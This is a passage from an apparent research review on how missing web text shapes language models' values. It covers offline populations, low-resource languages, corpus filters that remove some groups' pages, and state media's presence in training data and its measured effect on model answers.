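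These gaps look small partly because non-users are a small share of the population. If they made up 17 percent of the combined sample, the bias formula for fixed groups implies that a 7.7-point gap in the average would mean their answers differed by about 45 points from those of the internet users who stood in for them. A three-point gap would mean a difference of about 18 points. Weights can therefore give a good estimate for Germans as a whole while misrepresenting those who are offline.

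### When similar people are not available

Schnell, Noack and Torregroza (2017) took non-internet surveys from 28 countries and treated the respondents who used the internet as if they had answered a web survey. They argue that poor health itself may keep people offline, in which case health data would be missing not at random and weighting could not correct the error. This matters for values because health can influence them. A bedridden widow, for example, may have firmer views on what children owe their parents than a healthy neighbor of the same age and education.

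*Does Including Internet Users in the Mail Mode Improve the Data Quality* cites studies in which adding people without internet access improved a panel's estimates of political interest and election results, though several studies still found errors afterward. Weighting might also have improved the estimates, because adding these people corrects the panel's mix of ages and education levels, which weights can also adjust.

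The German result also depends on having internet users who resemble the people offline, and Germany has many older internet users with little schooling. In a district where only the schoolteacher and a few traders are online, positivity fails, and a researcher would learn little about what farmers think by reweighting the answers of those online.

Any remaining difference also matters more where more people are offline. Suppose non-users still differ from users by 10 points on some moral question after adjustment. Leaving them out would shift the average by half a point among German adults under 75, 5 percent of whom are offline, and by 5.8 points in Africa, where 58 percent of people are offline.

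Handing out devices would not quickly get non-users to publish online. Grewenig and colleagues gave everyone they visited a tablet for the survey, but 79 percent of non-users asked the interviewer for help, compared with 36 percent of internet users. They concluded that surveying most non-users online would not be feasible even with the equipment.

### Silent internet users

In rich countries, people who are online but silent could cause more bias than people who are offline. If a quarter of a platform's users produce nearly all of its posts, the other three quarters are effectively missing. A 10-point difference between the two groups would shift the average by about 7.5 points, fifteen times the effect of the same difference between German internet users and non-users.

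There is much clearer evidence on how much people post than on how far frequent posters and silent readers differ on moral questions. As in the American volunteering surveys, adjusting for age, education and place may not be enough, because posting probably also depends on how strongly people feel and how much they enjoy arguing, which censuses do not record.

Differences in how often people post can also distort the distribution of opinion without moving the average. Suppose 20 percent of people strongly support a ban on abortion, 20 percent strongly oppose it, and 60 percent hold views in between. If people at either extreme post three times as often as those in the middle, moderates will write only a third of the posts. The average position in the posts would still match the population's, but a model trained on them would learn that most people hold extreme views.

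The European Social Survey has included questions about people's internet use, whether they post about politics online, and their personal values. Researchers could use it to compare the values of internet users who post and those who don't, before and after adjusting for age, education and place. Political posts are only one kind of web text, so the result might not hold for advice columns or parenting forums.

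### Testing the effect on a model

No study appears to have traced a particular model's answer to the absence of a particular offline population. Fan and colleagues could train one model with opted-out pages and another without them, but this comparison is impossible for pages that were never written. Researchers could instead remove pages written by internet users who resemble an offline group from the training data and measure how much the model's answers change. This would miss any views found only among people offline.

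A cheaper test would be to ask a model, internet users and non-users in one country the same survey questions. If the model's answers were closer to those of the internet users, even after adjusting for age, education and where people live, missing text could plausibly explain the difference. Post-training could also explain it, because the people who rate answers at that stage are usually internet users too.

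## Languages with little text online

A community whose language has few websites can leave little trace in web data, even if its members post every day. Researchers can check whether models represent values less accurately for countries whose languages have less text, because software can identify the language of most web pages and surveys record people's values in many countries. Several studies suggest that they do. But countries with little text usually differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

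### Pages and speakers

About 42 percent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, more than twice the language's share of the world's speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives both shares for eight large languages.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of world's speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
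| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

The differences among smaller languages are much greater. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese, which has 68 million speakers but very little text online, with Icelandic, which has about 350,000 speakers and a substantial amount. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) puts Icelandic at 0.0415 percent of the pages in a September 2025 crawl. W3Techs' *Usage of Javanese as content language broken down by data center providers* (2026) reports only that fewer than 0.1 percent of websites use Javanese, which is also true of nearly all the world's other languages.

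Assamese, a language of northeastern India with 23.6 million speakers, accounts for 0.004 percent of pages in a 2026 crawl, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' skills in 30 languages. In a crawl of 2.2 billion pages, that share would mean about 90,000 pages in Assamese, or one for every 270 speakers, while Icelandic's share would mean about 900,000 pages, or 2.6 per speaker.

The true gap may be smaller, because the software that identifies each page's language probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. It also recognizes only 160 languages. Achinese and Buginese, both spoken in Indonesia, are not among them, so Common Crawl has no figure for either.

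Khanna and Li classify about 2,000 languages as "Invisible Giants", which people use widely offline but hardly at all online. A language counts as widely used if its vitality, a score based on speaker numbers and everyday use, is above the median for all 7,613 living languages. Most of the 2,000 therefore probably have far fewer speakers than Javanese, although Khanna and Li describe them as languages with millions of speakers.

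Estimates for large languages also depend on what researchers count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5 percent of websites. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, an attempt to estimate the whole web, puts English at 20 percent of pages and Chinese at 19 percent. For a model trained on Common Crawl, the language shares in that archive are the most relevant, though developers may sample small languages more often during training.

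### An early test with GPT-4

Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language's share of the web predicts how well a model reproduces the values of its speakers in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They chose 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili, favoring languages spoken mainly in one country. For each pair, they put 94 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in that language and told the models to answer as a citizen of that country. They then compared the models' answers with the average answers of people surveyed in the same language, 29,590 people in all.

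An answer counted as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half that average. If people averaged 4 on a ten-point scale, for example, a model's answer of 2 or 6 was an error. A language's share of websites, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 72 percent of the variance in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44 percent for GPT-4o. On this scale, a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent counts as much as a rise from 1 to 10 percent. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most.

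These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 21 pairs. The approximate 95 percent confidence intervals are 43 to 88 percent for GPT-4-turbo and 10 to 72 percent for GPT-4o. The link between the amount of text and accuracy is probably real for both models, but the evidence that it is weaker for GPT-4o is not strong. The link also looks weaker partly because GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4-turbo on some languages with plenty of text, especially American English.

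The error rule may exaggerate the link. Suppose people in one country average 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 means that divorce is never justifiable. The rule counts a model's answer of 3 as an error, although it is off by only one point. If people in another country average 8, an answer of 4.1 does not count as an error, although it is off by 3.9 points. Countries with strict moral views would therefore show more errors on such questions even if the model missed by the same distance everywhere. Some of the countries with the least text probably have stricter views than Germany or Japan.

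Models made fewer errors in Hindi and Swahili than these languages' small shares of web text would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because many people in India and Kenya use English, so a model could learn about these countries without much Hindi or Swahili text. But Indians who write in English online tend to be better educated than the average Hindi speaker, so a model could learn more about their views than about those of people who speak only Hindi.

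### Newer models when the country is named

Nobody appears to have repeated this regression with the models of 2026, but newer models do well when a prompt names the country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6-Plus what share of people in each of 40 countries would choose each answer on ten indicators from the World Values Survey. They placed the results on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

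On average, the models placed a country between 0.15 and 0.24 units from its position in the latest survey. The average country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map, so the models clearly distinguished between countries. The models' mean error by country ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand.

Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, even though Japanese is one of the best-represented languages on the web. Daryani and colleagues conclude that the amount of text alone may not explain which countries a model represents well. Their data suggest that a model may also be wrong about a country because much of its text is old. All four countries are among the 16 whose values had clearly moved in one direction or reversed since about 2000. When a prompt gave no year, the models' answers fitted surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older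 than the latest one.

These results cannot show how much models have improved since GPT-4o, because the two studies scored answers differently. Daryani and colleagues also included only countries with at least three surveys, which left out Ethiopia and Tajikistan, two of the countries where GPT-4o had done worst. The models may also have been trained on published World Values Survey results, in which case they could place a country correctly without having learned much from what its people wrote.

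Language models also still have gaps in their factual knowledge of cultures. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote in 11 language groups. Models that handled a language well often lacked knowledge of its culture, which is consistent with uneven training data. The questions tested facts, so the results don't show whether the models' values were also skewed.

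### The values models express by default

Most people don't name a country when they ask a chatbot for advice. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first large studies of whose opinions a model expresses in this situation. They combined 353 questions from the World Values Survey with 2,203 from Pew Research Center polls, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). According to Kazemi and colleagues' summary, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country moved the answers toward that country's views, but some of the new answers relied on harmful stereotypes.

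Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with national surveys and found that their default values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that naming a country brought the later models closer to the surveys for 71 to 81 percent of countries. For the rest, it didn't help or moved the answers further away.

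The 2026 models still give skewed answers when no country is specified. When Daryani and colleagues asked about "a population of adults", the answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Much of that distance is unavoidable, because no single answer can match 40 countries, but always giving the world average would have reduced it to about 0.40 units.

A model's values may differ considerably from those of even the most similar country. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values, such as tradition, achievement and concern for others. The study treated each model's repeated answers as a distribution and measured its distance from the distribution in each country. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, but most models were further than that from even their closest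 country. About 92 percent of the squared distance came from differences in average values, and the rest from differences in how widely the answers varied.

If this is right, describing a model as having Western values is too simple. The model may be closer to Sweden than to Egypt but unlike either. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to alignment practices that make models stable and controllable. Comparing finished models with countries cannot show that these practices are the cause, since the same models might have answered this way before post-training. Some of the distance between models and countries could also come from the format, because the researchers questioned the models in 625 scenarios, while people answered an ordinary questionnaire.

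National comparisons are least informative for many of the languages with the least text online. The World Values Survey interviews people in a country's official languages, and Javanese is not a national official language of Indonesia. A model could match the Indonesian average and still misrepresent Javanese speakers.

### Fluency and cultural fit

If more text brings a model closer to a people's values, models that are better at a language should reproduce its speakers' values more accurately. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with three sizes of Google's Gemma model and three OpenAI models. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and compared the share of favorable replies with real survey results. They didn't name a country, so the language of the prompt was the only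 clue to whose views they wanted.

The more capable Gemma models matched the surveys better in all four languages. The more capable OpenAI models did so only in English, and in Dutch they matched the surveys less well. Language skill may help up to a point, after which other things matter more. The test included only three models from each company, so differences in how the companies trained them could also explain the pattern.

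A better predictor of cultural fit was whether a model gave consistent answers when asked about the same topic again. This is partly because inconsistency limits how closely a model's answers can match a survey. If its answers in two runs correlate at only 0.25, then under the usual assumptions about random error, neither run can be expected to correlate with a survey at more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25. A model could therefore appear to gain cultural understanding just by answering more consistently.

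Danish and Dutch also provided a test of where the models' values come from, because most speakers of each language live in one or two countries. If a model learned its values mainly from pretraining, its Danish answers should resemble the views of Danes, and if English post-training mattered more, they should resemble those of Americans. Five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones when prompted in Dutch, and three matched them better than Danish ones when prompted in Danish. None showed this pattern when prompted in Portuguese.

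This result doesn't fit the idea that more text in a language always brings a model closer to its speakers' values. Dutch has several times as many speakers as Danish and presumably more text, but the models' answers in Dutch showed more American bias. The test isn't decisive, because Danes, the Dutch and Americans agree on many questions. Most of the countries in the study correlated with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, while no model's correlation with a survey exceeded about 0.4. With so much noise in the answers, small differences between countries are hard to detect.

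*CultureScope* (2025) also separated language from culture, using questions about Spanish and Chinese culture. It found that a model's performance depended on how well it knew the culture, not just the language, and that extended reasoning didn't reliably make up for missing knowledge. A developer could therefore improve a model's Javanese by training it on translated English textbooks without teaching it much about how Javanese families settle disputes.

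### Moral judgments in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some dilemmas were translated from English or Chinese into the other languages. Others came from UniMoral, a collection in which native speakers judged the dilemmas separately in each language, so translation could not explain differences in the results.

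On UniMoral, the models agreed most with native speakers in English, where they scored 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The ranking roughly follows the amount of web text in each language, with English first and Arabic and Hindi last. Russian is an exception because it has more pages in Common Crawl than Spanish or Chinese but scored lower.

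These scores are good evidence that models serve some languages worse, but they don't show that the models learned the wrong values. A model that misunderstands a Hindi dilemma can disagree with Hindi speakers even if it shares their principles. Native speakers of some languages may also disagree with one another more, which would lower the highest score a model could reach. Researchers could check for misunderstanding by testing the model on the facts of each dilemma before asking for a judgment.

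The models' explanations were more alike than their judgments. Farid and colleagues examined the explanations given by Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the 13 models, and found that utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its consequences, was most common in every language except Hindi, where the model relied more on duties. Another language model labeled the explanations, and one expert checked 40 of them.

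To see whether training data could explain these patterns, the researchers examined OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public. They used a tool to find passages in the data that shared phrases with the model's answers. Only about 3 percent of the text in its English answers matched the training data word for word, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, including 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish.

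Farid and colleagues conclude that models can draw on local text and still apply much the same moral ideas in every language. That would seriously challenge the simple account, because adding text in a language might then do little to change a model's moral reasoning. But the explanations came from Qwen and the matches from OLMo, so the evidence doesn't show either model doing both. They also caution that a matching passage did not necessarily cause an answer. A phrase such as "it is important to consider" could match thousands of pages that had no influence on the judgment.

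### Other explanations for a national gap

Wealth could produce a link between the amount of online text and model accuracy even if text had no effect. Rich countries have more websites per person, and their people tend to place more emphasis on self-expression. Three of the four models in Daryani and colleagues' study placed countries too far toward self-expression, an error that reduces accuracy less for countries that really are near that end of the scale. Researchers could adjust for national income, but with only about 20 countries they could hardly separate the effects of income and text, which are closely related. Comparing poor and rich regions where people speak the same language would work better.

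Translation can also create a gap between a model's answers and people's. An English item in the World Values Survey says that children suffer when a mother "works for pay". A native speaker who checked the Vietnamese version for Kazemi and colleagues found that it refers to a mother who "spends too much time working". People may well agree with the second statement and reject the first. If people and the model both answer the survey's Vietnamese wording, their answers can be compared with each other, but the gap for Vietnam still can't be compared with the gap for the United States. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing one language in several ways before comparing it with others.

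The format of a prompt matters too, as Libovický's results with different settings showed. Kazemi and colleagues asked for one citizen's answer, Rystrøm and colleagues asked for ten imaginary replies, and Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages for a whole population. A model might do well in one format and badly in another, especially in a language where it follows instructions less reliably. A gap that persists across all three formats would be more convincing than a gap found in only one.

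English-centered post-training is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because companies rarely publish their post-training data. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a large public collection of chatbot use. English made up 76.3 percent of them, although English speakers are an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. If developers use similar conversations to learn which answers people prefer, English speakers have even more influence on post-training than their large share of web pages would give them. Testing the same model before and after post-training would show which stage changed its answers.

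Surveys have errors of their own. Kazemi and colleagues accepted languages with as few as 175 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for a yes-or-no question even if the sample is random. Daryani and colleagues note that missing answers are concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Repeating the comparison with a second survey would reveal some of these errors, but not those that occur in both surveys because people are afraid to answer honestly.

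Censorship creates a different problem, because a language may have enough text online that still doesn't reflect people's views. GPT-4o's answers differed most from survey responses in Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, and three of these countries score below 50 out of 100 for internet freedom. People there may tell an interviewer things they wouldn't post online. Adding more pages of the same kind would not correct the model.

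### A design that would isolate missing text

The clearest test would vary only the amount of text in a language. Researchers could choose a language with plenty of pages, such as German, and train three otherwise identical models, one on all of its pages, one on a tenth of them and one on a hundredth, adding English pages to keep the total amount of text constant. Each model would then answer the same survey questions in German, and the researchers would compare its answers with those of German respondents.

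Germany's wealth, the translation of the questions and the errors in the survey would be the same for all three models, so these factors could not explain a difference in the models' answers. If the answers moved further from German opinion with each reduction in German training text, the missing text would be the likely cause. Repeating the training several times with each amount of German text would show how much the answers vary by chance.

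A fourth model could separate fluency from cultural fit. The researchers would fill the gap with English pages translated into German rather than left in English. This model would be trained on as much German as the first, but much less of it would come from German speakers. If it wrote good German but gave more American answers, the loss of local content would be the cause.

The researchers should test every model before post-training, and again after post-training in English and in German. If the models differed at first but gave the same answers after English post-training, the missing pages would matter little to users. If post-training in German removed the difference, developers could correct it without finding more web pages.

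Even this experiment would not fully reproduce the situation of a small language. Deleting German pages at random leaves a smaller but similar mix of publishers, whereas small languages often have an unusual mix. For instance, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in one large multilingual corpus. A more realistic version would delete most personal blogs and forum posts but keep government and news sites. There is also far more English writing about Germany than about Assam or Java, so a model trained on little German text could still learn about Germany from English.

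## What takes the place of absent groups in the corpus

When a group's text is missing from a corpus, nothing marks the gap, and the remaining text makes up a larger share of the total. If the missing text would have made up a fraction m of the corpus, every remaining share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m). For example, Fan and colleagues removed 8 percent of their tokens to respect opt-outs. A remaining site that had 10 percent of the text before the removal would have had 10.9 percent after it.

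Losing a group's own writing can change the text on a single subject far more than it changes the corpus as a whole. Suppose members of a fishing cooperative write ten pages about how they pass on their boats, and journalists, officials and tourists write another ten. If the members' pages disappear, the outsiders' share of the text on that subject rises from half to all. What a model learns about the cooperative then depends on who the outsiders are and why they wrote.

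### Filters that remove some groups more often

The filters that developers apply before training can delete more of one group's pages than another's, even if nobody intended them to.

C4, a corpus made from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, is the classic example. Its makers deleted every page containing any word from a list originally compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with and without this step. They used software trained on 60 million tweets and census data to estimate which variety of English each page used. The word list removed 42 percent of the pages classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English.

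In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 percent belonged to clusters of largely sexual text. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was more likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Its word list included "sex", so it could delete even a legislative debate about same-sex marriage. A filter like this removes arguments as well as groups, and giving more weight to each group's surviving pages would not restore those arguments.

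A filter can still have little effect on an average. In the earlier two-group example, group A supplied 800 pages and group B supplied 50, and 43 percent of all pages endorsed the norm. If a filter deleted 6.2 percent of A's pages and 42 percent of B's, regardless of their views, the figure would fall only to 42 percent, because B had so few pages originally. The greater loss would be in what a model could learn about B, since it would have 29 of B's pages instead of 50.

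GPT-3's developers filtered web pages with a classifier that favored those resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest. For instance, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the school and neighborhood traits together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

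Scores were also lower in counties that voted more heavily Republican in 2016, with a correlation of −0.33. Voting is a closer proxy for values than income is, although part of the correlation presumably reflects the difference between rural and urban areas.

Subject and style affected scores more than place did. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food, after adjustment for style and length. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored five points lower than those that didn't, which puts people writing about their duties to their parents at a disadvantage. The classifier also gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, so it would not have corrected the shift toward misinformation that opt-outs cause.

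Later tests of newer filters found patterns similar to those in C4 and GPT-3. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and ran another page from each site through ten filters. The texts chosen as examples of good text largely determined which subjects the filters kept. When a classifier trained on Wikipedia dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it dropped about a fifth of those by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma". Classifiers whose examples were pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave news sites high scores.

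Even software that only checks whether a page is in English can change the mix of outlooks. If a developer kept only the 10 percent of pages that one such program scored as most clearly English, 32 percent of the pages by self-described Christians would remain. Another program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because some Asian pages mix English with another language.

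These filters did not always work against people with less power. Individuals' pages survived more often than organizations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can pay for editing. The classifiers gave somewhat lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations, but scores had no significant relationship with a country's economic output.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) asked instead which people remain as subjects of the text after filtering. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from a 2024 crawl, found mentions of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and applied seven filters. The table shows how many mentions four of the filters removed. The postcolonial groups include people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

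| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The filters meant to remove harmful text removed more mentions of women than of men, partly because pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men and far more text overall, but left most of the harmful text in place. The Wikipedia-based filter kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

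Developers usually apply several filters in a row, so these effects can add up or partly cancel out. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because few of the recent technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed describe their filters in enough detail to reproduce them.

### Imitations and outsiders' accounts

Many but not all African Americans use African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 training corpora. It made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in 11 of them, and 0.0009 percent in the other, which was limited to educational pages. Filtering is part of the reason. The researchers tested 16 automatic filters on web pages, and 13 scored African American Language lower than the English associated with white Americans.

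Filters can keep only text that is already on the web. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation in African American Language higher than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts are online. Much of what the corpora contain instead is a poor record of how people speak.

Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to judge 1,054 texts from C4 that software had labeled as African American Language. The judges found none of its features in most of the texts. Even among the texts the software rated most likely to be African American Language, only 23 percent had any. Many were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true share of African American Language is therefore probably well below the published figures.

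The judges thought 51 percent of the texts in filtered C4 that did have such features were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to come from a human. Others came from corporate social media accounts that imitated the language to sell something, or from forum users who exaggerated it. Song lyrics are another large source. About 12 percent of the documents that the software had labeled shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip hop songs. Hip hop is an important part of Black culture, but its lyrics are a performance, and the training data doesn't mark them as different from how people talk in other settings, such as with their doctors.

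The judges also rated 24.5 percent of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9 percent as inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures are only a rough guide, because the judges agreed no more often than chance about stereotypes and only slightly more often than chance about appropriateness. They agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text, so the finding about imitation is more reliable.

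A search for African American Language in these corpora would therefore overstate how much its speakers had contributed. A developer who responded to the low count by giving these documents more weight would also give more weight to the advertisers and the lists of rappers.

Outsiders also influence how a group appears when they write about it in their own voice. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention Jewish or Arab people. The positive share was 73.2 percent for Jewish people and 65.7 percent for Arab people, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model pretrained on C4 showed a bias in the same direction, tending to pick the Jewish person when asked who had a good quality and the Arab person when asked who had a bad one.

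The comparison shows that a group's image in a corpus can depend on which publishers remain in it, but the researchers did not show that the text caused the model's bias. News from the Middle East includes a lot of war coverage, which would lower the count of positive words even in sympathetic reporting, so the gap reflects both an outlet's attitude and its choice of subjects.

Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* that models often describe cultures from an outsider's point of view. In one of their examples, a Romanian boy asks for male role models and the system suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu because of his lasting impact on the country's history. Ceauşescu may be the best-known Romanian to a foreign reader, but few Romanian parents would want him as a role model for their children.

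An outsider's account can be more complete than a community's own. A community's website may leave out a family dispute or a minority that its leaders dislike, while a careful visitor may report both. Ideally a model would learn from both kinds of account, because having only one causes distortion. The size of the distortion will vary with the subject, since outsiders can usually observe a wedding more easily than the reasons a family gives for arranging it.

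### State media

Some publishers work hard to reach readers, and governments can fund a great deal of text through state media, which are outlets that a national government owns, runs or heavily influences. These range from broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, to outlets that governments control directly. Most are free to read, and many publish in several languages.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measured how much of this text reaches training corpora. The researchers matched the web addresses of state outlets against FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large corpora derived from Common Crawl, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. About 58 million were distinct, and the rest were copies from repeated crawls. They then labeled each outlet as independent or controlled, using State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets by funding, ownership and editorial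 control.

The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Most of the increase came in two jumps. In 2016, controlled pages more than doubled in number while independent pages stayed about the same. In late 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their former number while controlled pages changed much less. The researchers attribute the second jump to independent outlets opting out of crawling. They infer this from the page counts, so other changes in what Common Crawl collects may have contributed.

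The choice of ratings also affects the result. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. Voice of America supplies many of the English pages, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved its parent agency from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises, from 33 to 82 percent.

State media made up only 0.36 percent of English web pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above shows that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all English pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 percent, a drop of more than 90 percent, or 86 percent with the older ratings. Controlled outlets' share of English state media therefore surged mostly because independent public broadcasters disappeared from the corpus. Private newspapers are still available for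 training, unless they have opted out too.

In several smaller languages, state media make up much more of the text. The last column of this table multiplies the two before it.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
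| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

A high share of state media is not necessarily harmful. Public broadcasters without government control supply all the state media pages in Māori, and without them the language would have even less text online. The label "controlled" also doesn't distinguish between governments. It covers the Chinese news agency Xinhua and, since 2025, the American agency behind Radio Free Asia, although the two are unlikely to agree about Uyghurs. But a high share does mean that a few editors, rather than many ordinary speakers, write much of a model's training text in the language.

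Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreigners. In a case study of government-controlled outlets, researchers found 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. They grouped the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained only facts from Russian outlets. In most topics concerning Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 percent of the facts. A Russian article might say that the peninsula "rejoined Russia" where a Ukrainian one says that Russia annexed it. The article counts were much closer in the two countries' own languages, at 31,000 for Russia and 17,951 for Ukraine. Private and foreign newspapers also cover the war in English, so the imbalance in a whole corpus would be smaller.

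### From state media to a model's answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct evidence that such text changes models' output. It combines six studies, most of them about China, because no single study could trace the text from a government office to a commercial chatbot.

Researchers searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn largely from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences that match articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent), about 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched. Such text can therefore make up a large part of what a corpus contains on the subject the government cares about, even if it is a small part of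 the whole corpus.

The 1.64 percent is also about eight times the 0.2 percent of Chinese pages that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* traced to state outlets' websites. The two studies used different corpora and definitions, but copying probably explains much of the gap. Brandon Stewart, one of the paper's authors, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that newspapers, apps and ordinary websites repeat official phrasing. A filter that blocks only official websites would miss these copies. Readers also lose the warning they would usually get from seeing the source, because models, in Stewart's words, "separate the message from the messenger".

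In the second study, researchers gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. This suggests that companies with undisclosed training data have used the same material, or copies of it.

In the third study, an experiment, researchers continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated articles. They then asked the original and altered models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. With as few as 6,400 added documents, the altered model's answer was more favorable to the government than the original's nearly 80 percent of the time when the question was in Chinese. If the articles had no effect, that figure would have been about half. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect,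 so additional Chinese text alone does not explain the change. Answers in other languages also shifted, most of all in languages with similar writing systems.

The experiment used only 6,400 articles, about one for every 480 matching documents in CulturaX, but they came in a concentrated batch at the end of the model's training. They would presumably have had much less effect if scattered among billions of others. The experiment therefore shows how a model's answers can change, but not how far state media have changed those of any commercial model.

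The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who did not know which language each answer came from rated the Chinese one as more favorable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with questions real users had asked, and it was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in answers to questions about Russia and North Korea.

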